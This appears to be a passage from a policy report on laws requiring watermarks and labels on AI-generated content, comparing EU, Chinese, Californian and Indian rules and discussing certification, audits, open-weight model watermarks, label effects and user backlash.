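Only the EU and China require a hidden mark on AI-generated text. China requires it in the file's metadata, while the EU code calls for a watermark in the words of a chatbot's longer answers. A provider can mark text everywhere, as Anthropic does, or vary the mark by market, as OpenAI does.

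Visible labels are harder to standardise. A provider can sell pictures without visible labels to customers in China if it keeps the logs, but India's general duty to label realistic AI content has no obvious exception for this. In California, the provider needs no one's permission to omit the visible label. California's rules on visible labels would therefore allow ByteDance's default for Seedance 2.0, but its files need the hidden mark if the public in California can use the service.

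The provider usually knows where a customer is, but not where the customer will publish. It could put hidden marks in all its output and choose the visible label based on the customer's location. This would still fail when someone uses a VPN or sends the file abroad, so the platform that receives the file may have to add the missing label.

The rules conflict most sharply over personal information. China requires providers to check customers' identities and to keep logs when a customer gets unlabelled content. California forbids providers from requiring more personal information for access to an AI system than is "strictly necessary" to comply with the act. Read literally, this could stop a provider from requiring an email address to open an account. A court may well interpret it more narrowly, but a provider that extended China's identity checks to Californian customers would clearly risk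 breaking the law.

The safest solution is to put a random number in each file and keep separate customer records for each market. The Chinese service could then link the numbers to verified customers, while the Californian service would not need to keep that link. A provider that put account numbers in the watermarks could not separate the markets like this, and would also face problems under European data protection law. No regulator automatically accepts another's approval, so the provider would have to demonstrate compliance in each market.

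## Testing, certification and penalties

The EU and California require marks that are robust or very hard to remove, and India requires permanent ones, but no regulator has set a numerical standard that a watermark must meet. A provider therefore can't know in advance whether its watermark is good enough, and an authority seeking to fine one would struggle to prove that its watermark falls short.

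It is normal for a law not to specify numbers. Besides the Clean Air Act, Nemecek and colleagues cite the Americans with Disabilities Act, which names no technical standard for websites. The rules that implement it require websites to follow published accessibility guidelines. Watermarking laws have no such rules, and even the EU code lets signatories use their own tests for now.

Around 2000, Kutter and Petitcolas complained in *Fair evaluation methods for image watermarking systems* that researchers had been presenting "robust" watermarks since the early 1990s without ever using the same criteria.

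Two recent tests of the same watermark produced very different detection rates. In the larger test by Nemecek's team, SynthID-Text's detector recognised 86.6% of unedited passages of up to 200 tokens, at a 1% false positive rate. *Watermarks Without Verification*, which Nemecek and Ayday co-wrote, reports 39% for passages of 200 tokens, with the same method, Gemma model and false positive rate. The most likely reason for the difference is the prompts, since one test had the model continue text from web pages and the other had it answer questions. A provider that could choose its own prompts could truthfully report either figure.

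### Why companies may prefer an easy test

Nemecek and colleagues think the gap persists partly because it suits companies. They warn of symbolic compliance, in which a company appears to follow a rule without achieving its purpose. A company can earn goodwill by announcing a watermark even if no one can check it. A strong watermark with a reliable detector costs money to run securely, and users may leave for a competitor that doesn't mark its output. That fear has some basis, as the press reported that Claude users cancelled subscriptions after Anthropic announced its watermark. Changes in policy are another risk. A 2023 US executive order promoted watermarking, but the next administration revoked it in 2025, so a company that had invested early might have seen little return.

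Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) argue in *Watermarking* that the EU code creates a further problem. A provider that makes its text detector more reliable weakens its grounds for restricting access to it, and the provider largely controls how quickly the detector improves.

These arguments show that companies have reasons to do the minimum, but they don't show that any particular company has done so. Google published its text method and tested it on nearly 20 million live answers, which is far more than symbolic compliance would require. But no outsider can repeat that test. *Watermarks Without Verification* lists what a provider could release with little effort to allow such checks: pairs of outputs with the watermark on and off, the detector's scores, and the settings in use. The settings matter because a provider may switch the watermark off where the model has little choice of words,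 and outsiders would not know how much of its output was unmarked.

### Standards in progress

On 8 August 2025, the engineers' association IEEE (2025) released IEEE 3361, a standard for testing how well invisible watermarks survive damage. According to IEEE, it includes test cases, metrics and robustness requirements for images, video, audio and documents. A working group on tracing data leaks wrote it, so it was probably not written mainly for AI output. The EU code appeared ten months later and still treated recognised benchmarks as a future development.

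Europe's standards bodies are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's request for such standards covers Articles 9 to 15, on high-risk systems, but not Article 50. Even that work has been slow, and in October 2025 the bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC (2025), adopted what they called exceptional measures to speed it up.

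The most advanced international project is a draft standard for watermarking media files, Part 3 of a series called JPEG Trust. It comes from the committee that created the JPEG image format, which works under ISO, the international standards organisation, and the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. JPEG (2026) presents the draft as a direct response to governments' calls for watermarks. The draft includes methods for assessing watermarks and was out for a vote by April, according to SIGMM Records' *About Antonio Pinheiro*, which collects the committee's reports. ISO lists it as still in the enquiry phase, when members comment on a draft. The standard could establish how to measure robustness, but a regulator would still have to set the score needed to pass.

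In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on watermarks and how to evaluate them, but *Watermarks Without Verification* finds the guidance too general to use as a test. In its AI Action Plan, the government also asks NIST to turn its deepfake evaluation programme into a guideline and a voluntary benchmark.

Academic benchmarks are developing faster. Nemecek's team found no community benchmark for video, but *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, published in October 2026, offers an open-licence benchmark for video, images and audio.

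### A shared benchmark with public scores

Nemecek and colleagues propose a system with three layers: technical requirements, independent audits and enforcement. They would start by combining the existing benchmarks into one library. Any provider that claimed to comply would submit its watermarking system through the library's interface. The library would apply standard edits to the output, run the detector and publish the scores in a public register. The provider would also have to declare the watermark strength and detection threshold it planned to use in its product, so that auditors could check that it hadn't submitted a different version for testing.

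NIST updates its standards too slowly for AI, so under the proposal a consortium of companies and researchers would maintain the library, while NIST kept the register and issued certificates. This would speed up updates, but it would also let companies help write the tests for their own watermarks. The consortium would need enough independent members to stop providers from voting down edits that their watermarks don't survive.

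A draft scorecard rates most properties from zero to five. The table gives some examples.

| Property | What earns five points |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression | At least 95% of images stay detectable down to quality 20 |
| Rotation and cropping | The mark survives a rotation of 10° and a 15% central crop |
| Noise in audio | The mark survives noise with a hundredth of the sound's power |
| False positive rate | Below 0.1% on human-made content |
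| True positive rate | At least 95% with 1% false positives, and at least 90% with 0.1% |
| Reproducibility | At least two independent laboratories have confirmed the results with a public test suite |
| Known failures | The provider publishes them |

Even a detector with the best score makes many errors when used on many texts. If an exam board checked a million human-written essays, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them, and one with a rate of 1% would flag about 10,000. The board would need an appeals procedure in either case.

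The pass marks are separate from the points. As described earlier, sensitive uses require 90% detection with at most 1% false positives, while critical uses require 95% detection with at most 0.1%. The pass marks and points are poorly matched, because a detector that recognised 90% of marked content with 0.1% false positives could earn full points and still fail the critical standard.

Testing for a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1% also takes a large sample. If a detector raises no false alarms on n unmarked items, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 unmarked items if there are no false alarms, or about 4,700 if there is one.

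Small samples can also let bad systems pass. A detector that recognises 88% of marked items overall has roughly a one in ten chance of reaching 90% in a test of 500 items. A provider allowed ten attempts with fresh samples would probably pass at least once, so the register should show every attempt.

Small developers could find even a free benchmark burdensome. Nemecek and colleagues reply that submitting a system should require little more than uploading a file if public funds pay for the library, and that SynthID-Text already comes with a widely used open-source toolkit. The EU code instead lets a small company rely on tests its model supplier has already run. This saves money, but the supplier's results may not apply if the company has changed the model's settings or uses it for another kind of text.

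### Audits, and the lesson of the diesel scandal

A public score is weak evidence if the provider ran the test, so the second layer is independent audits before launch, at regular intervals afterwards, and after any serious failure. Auditors would mostly use black-box testing, submitting content and recording the result without seeing how the detector works. They would work on the provider's premises with a limited number of queries.

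A query limit meant to protect the watermark could make the certificate meaningless if it is too strict. Showing a false positive rate below 0.1% for each of ten edits would take at least 30,000 queries for the unmarked items alone.

The closest precedent is the testing of cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. Vendors pay accredited private laboratories to test their modules against the US standard FIPS 140-3, which adopts an international standard by reference. NIST validates the results and publicly lists the approved modules. Vendors take part because US government purchasing rules require validated modules.

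This precedent also answers much of the objection about trade secrets. A black-box test can measure error rates, but it can't show how a provider stores its keys. To check key storage, a laboratory would inspect the system under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the result. Makers of cryptographic modules already accept such inspections, and EU law protects trade secrets that companies disclose to market surveillance authorities.

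The comparison is weaker for attacks. A laboratory can check fairly definitively whether a module performs a standard encryption method correctly, but a new attack can defeat a watermark that has passed its test. Nemecek and colleagues would let outside researchers add new attacks to the library. Certificates should therefore expire after a set period, and a successful new attack should trigger a retest before then.

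Even without attackers, a fixed test gives providers an opportunity to cheat. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the standard laboratory test for years because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. The deception was discovered only after independent researchers measured emissions on the road. A provider could similarly recognise the benchmark's prompts and strengthen the watermark in its responses to them. It could also legally train its detector on JPEG images saved at quality 50 because the test used that setting, and neglect quality 45.

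In JPEG's public watermarking contest between February and April 2026, teams reported results on a known set of images, and the organisers retested the leading entries on images the teams had never seen. The retest made it harder to succeed by preparing for specific images, but teams could still prepare for the attacks, because the organisers had supplied them along with their default settings. An auditor should therefore also vary the strength of the attacks, and should collect content through ordinary accounts that the provider can't identify.

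### What a certificate should say

If an audited detector fails to find a mark in a disputed text, Delbianco and colleagues would have the provider issue a signed report with one of three verdicts: the provider's watermark is "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". The certificate behind the report would list the languages, lengths and edits for which the error rates hold. If the text fell outside that list, the verdict would be "inconclusive".

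Their simulation of a simplified text watermark shows why the list matters. They calibrated the detector on unedited texts so that it wrongly reported "not supported" for about 10% of marked texts. When they then replaced 15% of the words, the detector made this error for 80% to 99.8% of marked texts. A certificate based only on unedited output would therefore falsely reassure anyone checking text found on the internet.

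When calibrated on edited texts, the detector instead classed uncertain cases as inconclusive. With a tenth of the words replaced, it found support for the watermark in 24% of marked 200-token texts and was inconclusive on about two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it found support in 90%. The simulation only replaced single words, so the detector would probably do worse on paraphrased text.

Certifiers should also insist on measured results, because calculations can easily overestimate robustness. Suppose a long text starts with three times the signal that the detector needs, and each term in the score depends on five words. The detector can't identify which terms an editor has damaged, so the damaged ones still add noise. It can therefore lose only two-thirds of the signal, which happens once the editor has replaced about 20% of the words. A provider that counted only the undamaged terms would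 wrongly conclude that a ninth of the terms is enough, and that the watermark tolerates replacing 36% of the words. Delbianco and colleagues found almost exactly these two percentages in their simulation of texts of about 4,000 tokens.

A certificate also has to cover the specific key in use, because Dao and colleagues found that some keys raise far more false alarms than others. The provider would have to recalibrate and issue a new version of the certificate whenever it changed the key, the model or the detector.

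### Who pays, and what regulators would punish

The third layer of the proposal by Nemecek and colleagues bases the strictest duties on where an AI system is used rather than on the size of the company that made it. At the basic tier, every provider submits its system to the benchmark library and publishes the results. The higher tier applies to sensitive settings such as elections and education, and requires an accredited audit. The deployer that brings the system into that setting pays for the audit, rather than anyone who publishes an open model.

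This protects hobbyists and university laboratories, but a school that used a commercial writing tool would have to pay for the audit, even though only the tool's provider could give the auditor access to the detector and the key. The provider would probably commission one audit and spread the cost over all its customers. The proposal also suggests lower fees for small companies and less demanding levels of assurance for lower risks. Students' own chatbots would only have to meet the basic tier, even if the students used them for the same essays.

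Laboratories that depend on fees from the companies they test have a reason to be lenient. In the FIPS system, NIST reviews the laboratories' results before it approves a module. A watermark regulator could do the same and also retest a few certified systems each year at its own expense.

Penalties would increase with the seriousness of the failure. Nemecek and colleagues mention public lists of non-compliant systems, fines, and the loss of permission to operate in regulated sectors. NIST has no power to regulate, so in the United States the main sanction would be exclusion from government contracts, which matters little to a company that sells only to consumers. The EU already has substantial fines but no pass mark for deciding when they apply.

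A regulator should punish a false report more heavily than a poor result. If providers were fined for admitting that a watermark fails on translated text, they would have good reason not to test translations. A provider that disclosed the weakness could instead receive a deadline to fix it, or a certificate that excluded translated text. One that hid the weakness, or refused an audit, would face the full penalty.

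A law can't refer to a benchmark that doesn't exist, so the standards bodies have to act first. Nemecek and colleagues think the existing benchmarks could be combined within a year. Regulators could then cite them, and companies could submit systems voluntarily. Mandatory certification for sensitive uses would probably take two to four years, so late 2028 at the earliest if the work began now.

### One certificate for several countries

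Without an agreement between governments, a provider would need a separate audit in each market. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, offers a model. All members of its recognition arrangement accept a certificate based on tests by an accredited laboratory in one member country. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that NIST, the EU's notified bodies (the organisations that assess some high-risk products) and the Cyberspace Administration of China could recognise one another's audits of watermarks in the same way.

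The laws differ too much for one country's certificate to prove compliance everywhere. China's compulsory hidden label is metadata, for instance, so a Chinese certificate might not cover a watermark. Countries could more easily recognise each other's individual measurements. If a laboratory in California found that a watermark survived JPEG compression at quality 50 in 98% of cases, a European regulator could accept that figure and apply its own pass mark.

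Governments would probably be more reluctant to share inspections of watermark keys than editing tests. A European authority can repeat an editing test if it doubts the result, but it can't easily check what a foreign laboratory saw inside a provider's systems. Some providers would also hesitate to show their keys to a laboratory that answers to a foreign government.

### Tests for each level

The main test at level 1 is to apply the edits listed earlier to marked and unmarked content. Testers should report results for text separately by language, length and subject, because an average could hide a complete failure on short factual answers. They can run these tests without inspecting the key.

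An auditor may still need to inspect the keys if the provider promises that its marks don't identify users. *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that a provider could secretly give every customer a different key, and no outside test could tell this apart from using one key for everyone. Anthropic's assurance that its watermark can't be traced to a person may well be true, but only an auditor who can see how the company assigns its keys could confirm it.

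Level 2 adds forgery trials, in which testers would try to make the detector attribute genuine photographs and human-written texts to the provider. The rules have to specify the testers' resources, including the number of marked samples and detector queries and the time allowed. Otherwise "no successful forgeries" could mean an afternoon's work on one certificate and a six-month campaign on another. Even a long trial shows only that these testers failed, so the certificate should describe the attacks they tried.

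Auditors at level 2 would also examine how the provider creates, stores and replaces its keys. They could run a drill in which the provider declares a test key stolen, and measure how long verifiers take to stop treating that key's marks as proof of origin. Keeping signing keys in a module already validated under FIPS 140-3 would shorten the inspection, but that validation wouldn't show whether an outsider could copy the watermark from a finished picture.

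At level 3, auditors would test whether tracing identifies the right person. They could open accounts, generate content, edit it and ask the provider to identify the source. They would also need to check about 3,000 unmarked items against the full customer register, because checking against a small sample of accounts would miss most false matches. If no items matched, auditors could be reasonably confident that a search on unmarked content falsely points to a customer less than once in a thousand times.

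The rest of a level 3 audit concerns the people who can use the register. Auditors would compare every search with the court order that authorised it and check that the provider had deleted old entries on time. They could also submit unannounced requests with missing or invalid orders to see whether staff would hand over a name.

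## Generators that do not mark, and the case against strict mandates

A certificate covers only generators that somebody submits for testing, and a marking rule does nothing about content from generators that apply no mark. A provider that runs a model on its own servers controls every step from prompt to answer, so users can't switch the watermark off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), so anyone can run the model on their own computer.

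Most text watermarks are added at the last step of generation, when software picks each word using the model's probabilities. A user who controls that software can restore the ordinary random choice, which removes the watermark. Disabling one line of code was enough to remove the watermark from the image generator Stable Diffusion, according to *Beyond Watermarks*, which Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations ahead of the 2024 elections. California's coming ban on offering downloads of generators that don't mark their output won't affect copies people already have.

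Even where the AI Act applies, European authorities also have little power to enforce it against a company with no staff or assets in the EU. Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, warns that small countries might use lax rules to attract AI companies, as the Bahamas did with cryptocurrency firms.

### Building the watermark into the weights

Puccetti suggests structural marking for open-weight models, in which the developer changes the weights so that the model produces watermarked text even when ordinary software picks the words. One method is to train the model to imitate a copy of itself that uses a green-list watermark. The usual green-list detector then works on the trained model's output.

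Another method, GaussMark, adds a small random number to each of a chosen set of weights. The list of these numbers, ε, is the secret key. To test a text, the detector works out how much a slight increase in each chosen weight would raise the text's log-probability under the original model. If g is the list of these effects and σ is the standard deviation of the random numbers, the score is

Z = (ε · g) / (σ‖g‖)

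The score is high when the random changes made the text more likely. For text unrelated to the key, the score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This detector has to run the model, unlike the one for Aaronson's scheme.

People routinely modify the open models they download. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether watermarks survive these changes. They watermarked Meta's Llama 2, modified it in common ways and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. At a 5% false positive rate, the detectors recognised 99% of passages from the unmodified models. Storing the weights less precisely, which lets a model run on cheaper hardware, made almost no difference.

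Further training did much more damage. Detection fell to 35% for the imitation method and 48% for GaussMark after 500 steps of training all the weights on general web text, and to 22% and 29% after 2,500 steps. Training on mathematics problems weakened the watermark less in general text but more in mathematical text. In a trial with a much smaller model, imitating about 9 billion tokens of watermarked text instead of 40 million made the watermark last longer, but prolonged training on general text still eroded it. This method would take a lot of compute for a large model.

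Work from 2026 reports progress on parts of the problem. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a watermark that better survives when users merge several models by combining their weights. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that after a model is trained on instructions, its watermark can stay strong in general text but weaken in answers to instructions. This weakness is serious because most people use chatbots by giving them instructions.

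Puccetti notes that removing a structural watermark takes powerful hardware, which the average user may not have. But one person with the hardware can remove the watermark and publish the unmarked model for everyone else.

Even a durable structural watermark can show only that a text probably came from a particular model or a modified version of it, not who ran the model. Anyone with the weights can make the model write something vile, and the text will carry a genuine watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore don't consider forgery a fundamental problem for open models.

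### What a missing mark means

Suppose a social media feed contains 1,000 pictures: 700 photographs, 290 harmless AI pictures and 10 AI fakes made to deceive. If no generator adds marks, a picture chosen at random has a 30% chance of being artificial. If the services behind the harmless pictures mark all of them but the generator behind the fakes adds no marks, only 10 of the 710 unmarked pictures, or 1.4%, are artificial.

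A reader who assumes that every unmarked picture is a photograph will now be right almost every time. But every mistake will involve a picture made to deceive, and those pictures have become more believable through no effort by their makers. This effect grows stronger as the large providers mark their pictures more faithfully.

The chance of a fake is also higher than 1.4% when an unmarked picture would cause a scandal if it were real. If only 20 of the 700 photographs are as sensational as the fakes, one in three sensational unmarked pictures is a fake.

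CFR expects propagandists to develop models without watermarks so that people take the unmarked output for real. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* similarly argues that if people treat a watermark test as the authority on who wrote a text, technically skilled AI users will escape suspicion more easily than they do now. A detector that finds nothing should therefore report "no mark found" and not "written by a person".

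### Do labels make unlabelled content more believable?

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment on how labels affect belief. The 1,354 participants, about half from the United States and half from the EU, each judged the claims in 24 social media posts with pictures. The posts paired true or false claims with real photographs or AI images, with equal numbers of each of the four combinations.

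One group saw no labels. A second saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI image. A third saw labeling errors on one in three posts, where either an AI image had no label or a photograph had one.

Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the images were labeled (84.9% of the time) than when they weren't (82.1%). But the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. According to the paper's statistical model, the rate of correct rejection for a typical post of this kind fell by about three percentage points, from 72%. Labels also reduced people's willingness to believe true claims with AI images by about five points.

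The benefit against AI fakes was therefore about the same size as the harm from misleading photographs. In a feed with more misleading photographs than AI fakes, labels could increase the total number of false beliefs.

Participants seem to have taken the label as a sign that a claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true, although the label doesn't indicate whether a claim is accurate. They did so despite doubting the labels. Even in the group where every label was correct, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabeled AI images.

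A likely explanation is the "implied truth effect", which earlier research on misinformation warnings found. People who see warnings on some posts assume the others have passed a check.

The experiment is weaker evidence about fakes from generators that don't mark. The group with labelling errors rejected fewer AI fakes than the group with correct labels, but that could be because the unlabelled fakes carried no warning. This result doesn't show that a missing label made a fake more convincing than it would have been in a feed with no labels.

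Results from other studies are mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment on news headlines by Altay and Gilardi, in which labels did not affect belief in unlabelled items. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a probability sample of UK adults, found limited effects beyond the labelled text. According to a research summary in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels that warn of possible deception discourage sharing more than labels that only say AI was involved.

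All these experiments concern visible labels. A hidden mark can't mislead readers until a platform or detector shows them a message based on it, so the wording of that message matters a lot. Höltervennhoff and colleagues want platforms to explain that a label means content is AI-generated, not that it is false, but they call for research on whether such explanations would prevent the side effects.

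### The case against mandates

The fullest case against mandatory marking comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, Lisinska and Castro (2024) argue that marks are too easy to remove, and that people can avoid them by using open models or services in countries without marking laws. They also think mandates address the wrong problem. A voice impersonator can fake a recording without AI, a copied artwork infringes copyright whether a person or AI made it, and a sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even if everyone knows it is fake. An "AI-generated" label might also lead readers to distrust an accurate report.

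Lisinska and Castro would rather have creators voluntarily label trustworthy content, whether people or AI made it. Someone may believe a harmful fake that has lost its label, but little harm follows when a genuine government notice loses its label. ITIF's *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), a summary of the same report, lists their three recommendations: voluntary use of standards such as C2PA, public education, and separate measures against each kind of harm. For example, election law could require campaigns to disclose deceptive media however they made it, and laws against sharing intimate images could cover fakes.

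CFR is less hostile to watermarks. Klyman and DiResta think watermarks are worth pursuing because they make deception less convenient for ordinary users, though they do little to deter skilled adversaries. They also fear that requiring watermarks in every model would restrict how developers adapt open ones. They would regulate specific harms, such as intimate images made without consent, and develop other ways to detect AI content. One method uses the fact that an image model can often recreate another model's picture more easily than a real photograph. It needs no mark, so it could work on output from generators that don't add one.

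### What defenders of mandates can answer

Mandates are much more useful for sorting ordinary content than for stopping deception. Most people use a few large services and don't run models themselves, so if those services mark their output, platforms can label a great deal of AI content without the users' help. But people who want to deceive can choose a generator that doesn't mark its output, so a mandate could cover 99% of AI pictures and still miss most of the harmful fakes.

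Another reply is to combine several methods so they can cover one another's weaknesses. A watermark, for example, can survive when signed metadata is lost. But these methods work only if the provider applies them, so adding more of them to Claude's output does not mark the output of a model running on someone's laptop.

Defenders can also argue that untested marks cause false confidence. If a provider advertises a watermark that fails after ordinary editing, people will trust negative results that mean very little. Published error rates would correct that mistake, but they don't show how much content comes from generators that don't mark their output. A certificate could even add to the false confidence if people took "this detector finds 98% of our images" to mean "this detector finds 98% of AI images".

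Few rules eliminate the problem they address, so the argument that labels don't eliminate misinformation is also weaker than it looks. A cheap measure that helps platforms sort AI content may be worthwhile even if skilled deceivers evade it. The argument is stronger against an expensive strict duty, particularly if supporters of the duty justify the cost by promising to stop deliberate deception. Lisinska and Castro also call unremovable labels technically unfeasible, but Article 50 requires only what is feasible.

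### Signing genuine recordings in the camera

Kherraz proposes marking real images instead of AI-generated ones. A chip in the camera would sign the image data with a secret key as soon as the sensor's signal is converted into bits. Anyone could then check that the picture came from a real camera. A signed record of each later edit, in the C2PA format, would link the published version to the original.

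Signing photos in the camera avoids the problem of unmarked generators because a generator has no camera key to sign with. It also helps against fakes made without AI, such as an old war photograph presented as new, if the signed record includes the date and place. Regulators would deal with a limited number of camera manufacturers rather than every AI model in the world. Kherraz points to Blu-ray discs, where an industry body licenses manufacturers, gives players their own keys and can disable a player whose key has leaked.

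Editing is a major difficulty for signed photographs. Phones process pictures before saving them, and newspapers crop and brighten them, so the published picture rarely matches the signed bits exactly. Somebody could replace the whole picture with an AI image and record the replacement as the last edit. Readers would therefore have to compare the published picture with the original, which software could make easier. A forger could also display an AI picture on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera. The signature would be valid because the camera did record the light from the screen.

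Privacy is another problem. If each camera has its own key, anyone can link an anonymous picture of a protest to holiday photos from the same camera. If many cameras share a key, one leak discredits pictures from all of them. Kherraz prefers to give each camera a set of keys and have it choose one at random for each picture, but this only reduces the risk. With 100 keys, a photographer who publishes ten pictures has a 37% chance of using the same key at least twice.

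People can also draw wrong conclusions from a camera signature or its absence. For years, most genuine pictures will come from cameras that don't sign, and people may wrongly dismiss a witness's unsigned video as fake. A valid signature doesn't show that a picture's caption is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research in which people confused the credibility of a picture with the credibility of the indicator showing its origin.

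Still, they recommend exploring ways to certify authentic content. They cite an analysis of 67 papers that found people were more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. YouTube already shows the notice "Captured with a camera" when signed metadata supports it. This approach doesn't help with text, which isn't captured by a sensor, so Kherraz thinks research on AI watermarks should concentrate on text.

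### Do marks drive users away?

If marking makes a service less attractive, a strict duty could push users towards tools that don't mark. Some early evidence comes from Claude's watermark, which was announced in August 2026. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) reports that within days, dozens of people wrote on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions because of it. Business Insider interviewed four of them, and some provided proof of cancellation.

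One Claude user, Arturo Villarroya, works in public policy and had paid for a plan that starts at $100 a month. Villarroya worried that a watermark might remain in original writing that Claude had only translated or spell-checked, and planned to move to the coding tool Cursor and xAI's Grok, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Others feared trouble with clients or universities that restrict AI. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* quotes someone who asked why people outside the EU should have their work watermarked.

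The few dozen posts in these reports show that some customers dislike watermarks, but they are not evidence that many cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic said that cancellations had not risen overall, though it has an interest in saying so and made the statement only days after the announcement. Gizmodo adds that people often announce on X that they are cancelling AI subscriptions, and that some cited an unrelated newspaper article about the wife of Anthropic's chief executive.

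Users who switch to another large service may not avoid watermarks for long. xAI hasn't signed the provider section of the EU code, but Article 50 still applies to any system it offers in the EU. Users elsewhere have more choice, because a provider can limit marking to Europe, as OpenAI does by default with text. Running an open-weight model on a private computer is a more lasting way to avoid watermarks.

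Who leaves also matters more than how many people leave. If a random 1% of users switch to unmarked tools, the marks lose little of their value. But if that 1% includes most of the people who want to deceive someone, the marks lose much of their use against deception. We can't tell from the August reports which case applies, because people with honest worries about their reputation have the same reason to leave as people who want to pass off AI work as their own.

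Stricter duties could change which users switch to generators that do not mark. A watermark that identifies only the provider barely affects most users. If the provider also had to check identity documents and trace each text to an account, people with no wish to deceive anyone would have a reason to run a model at home.
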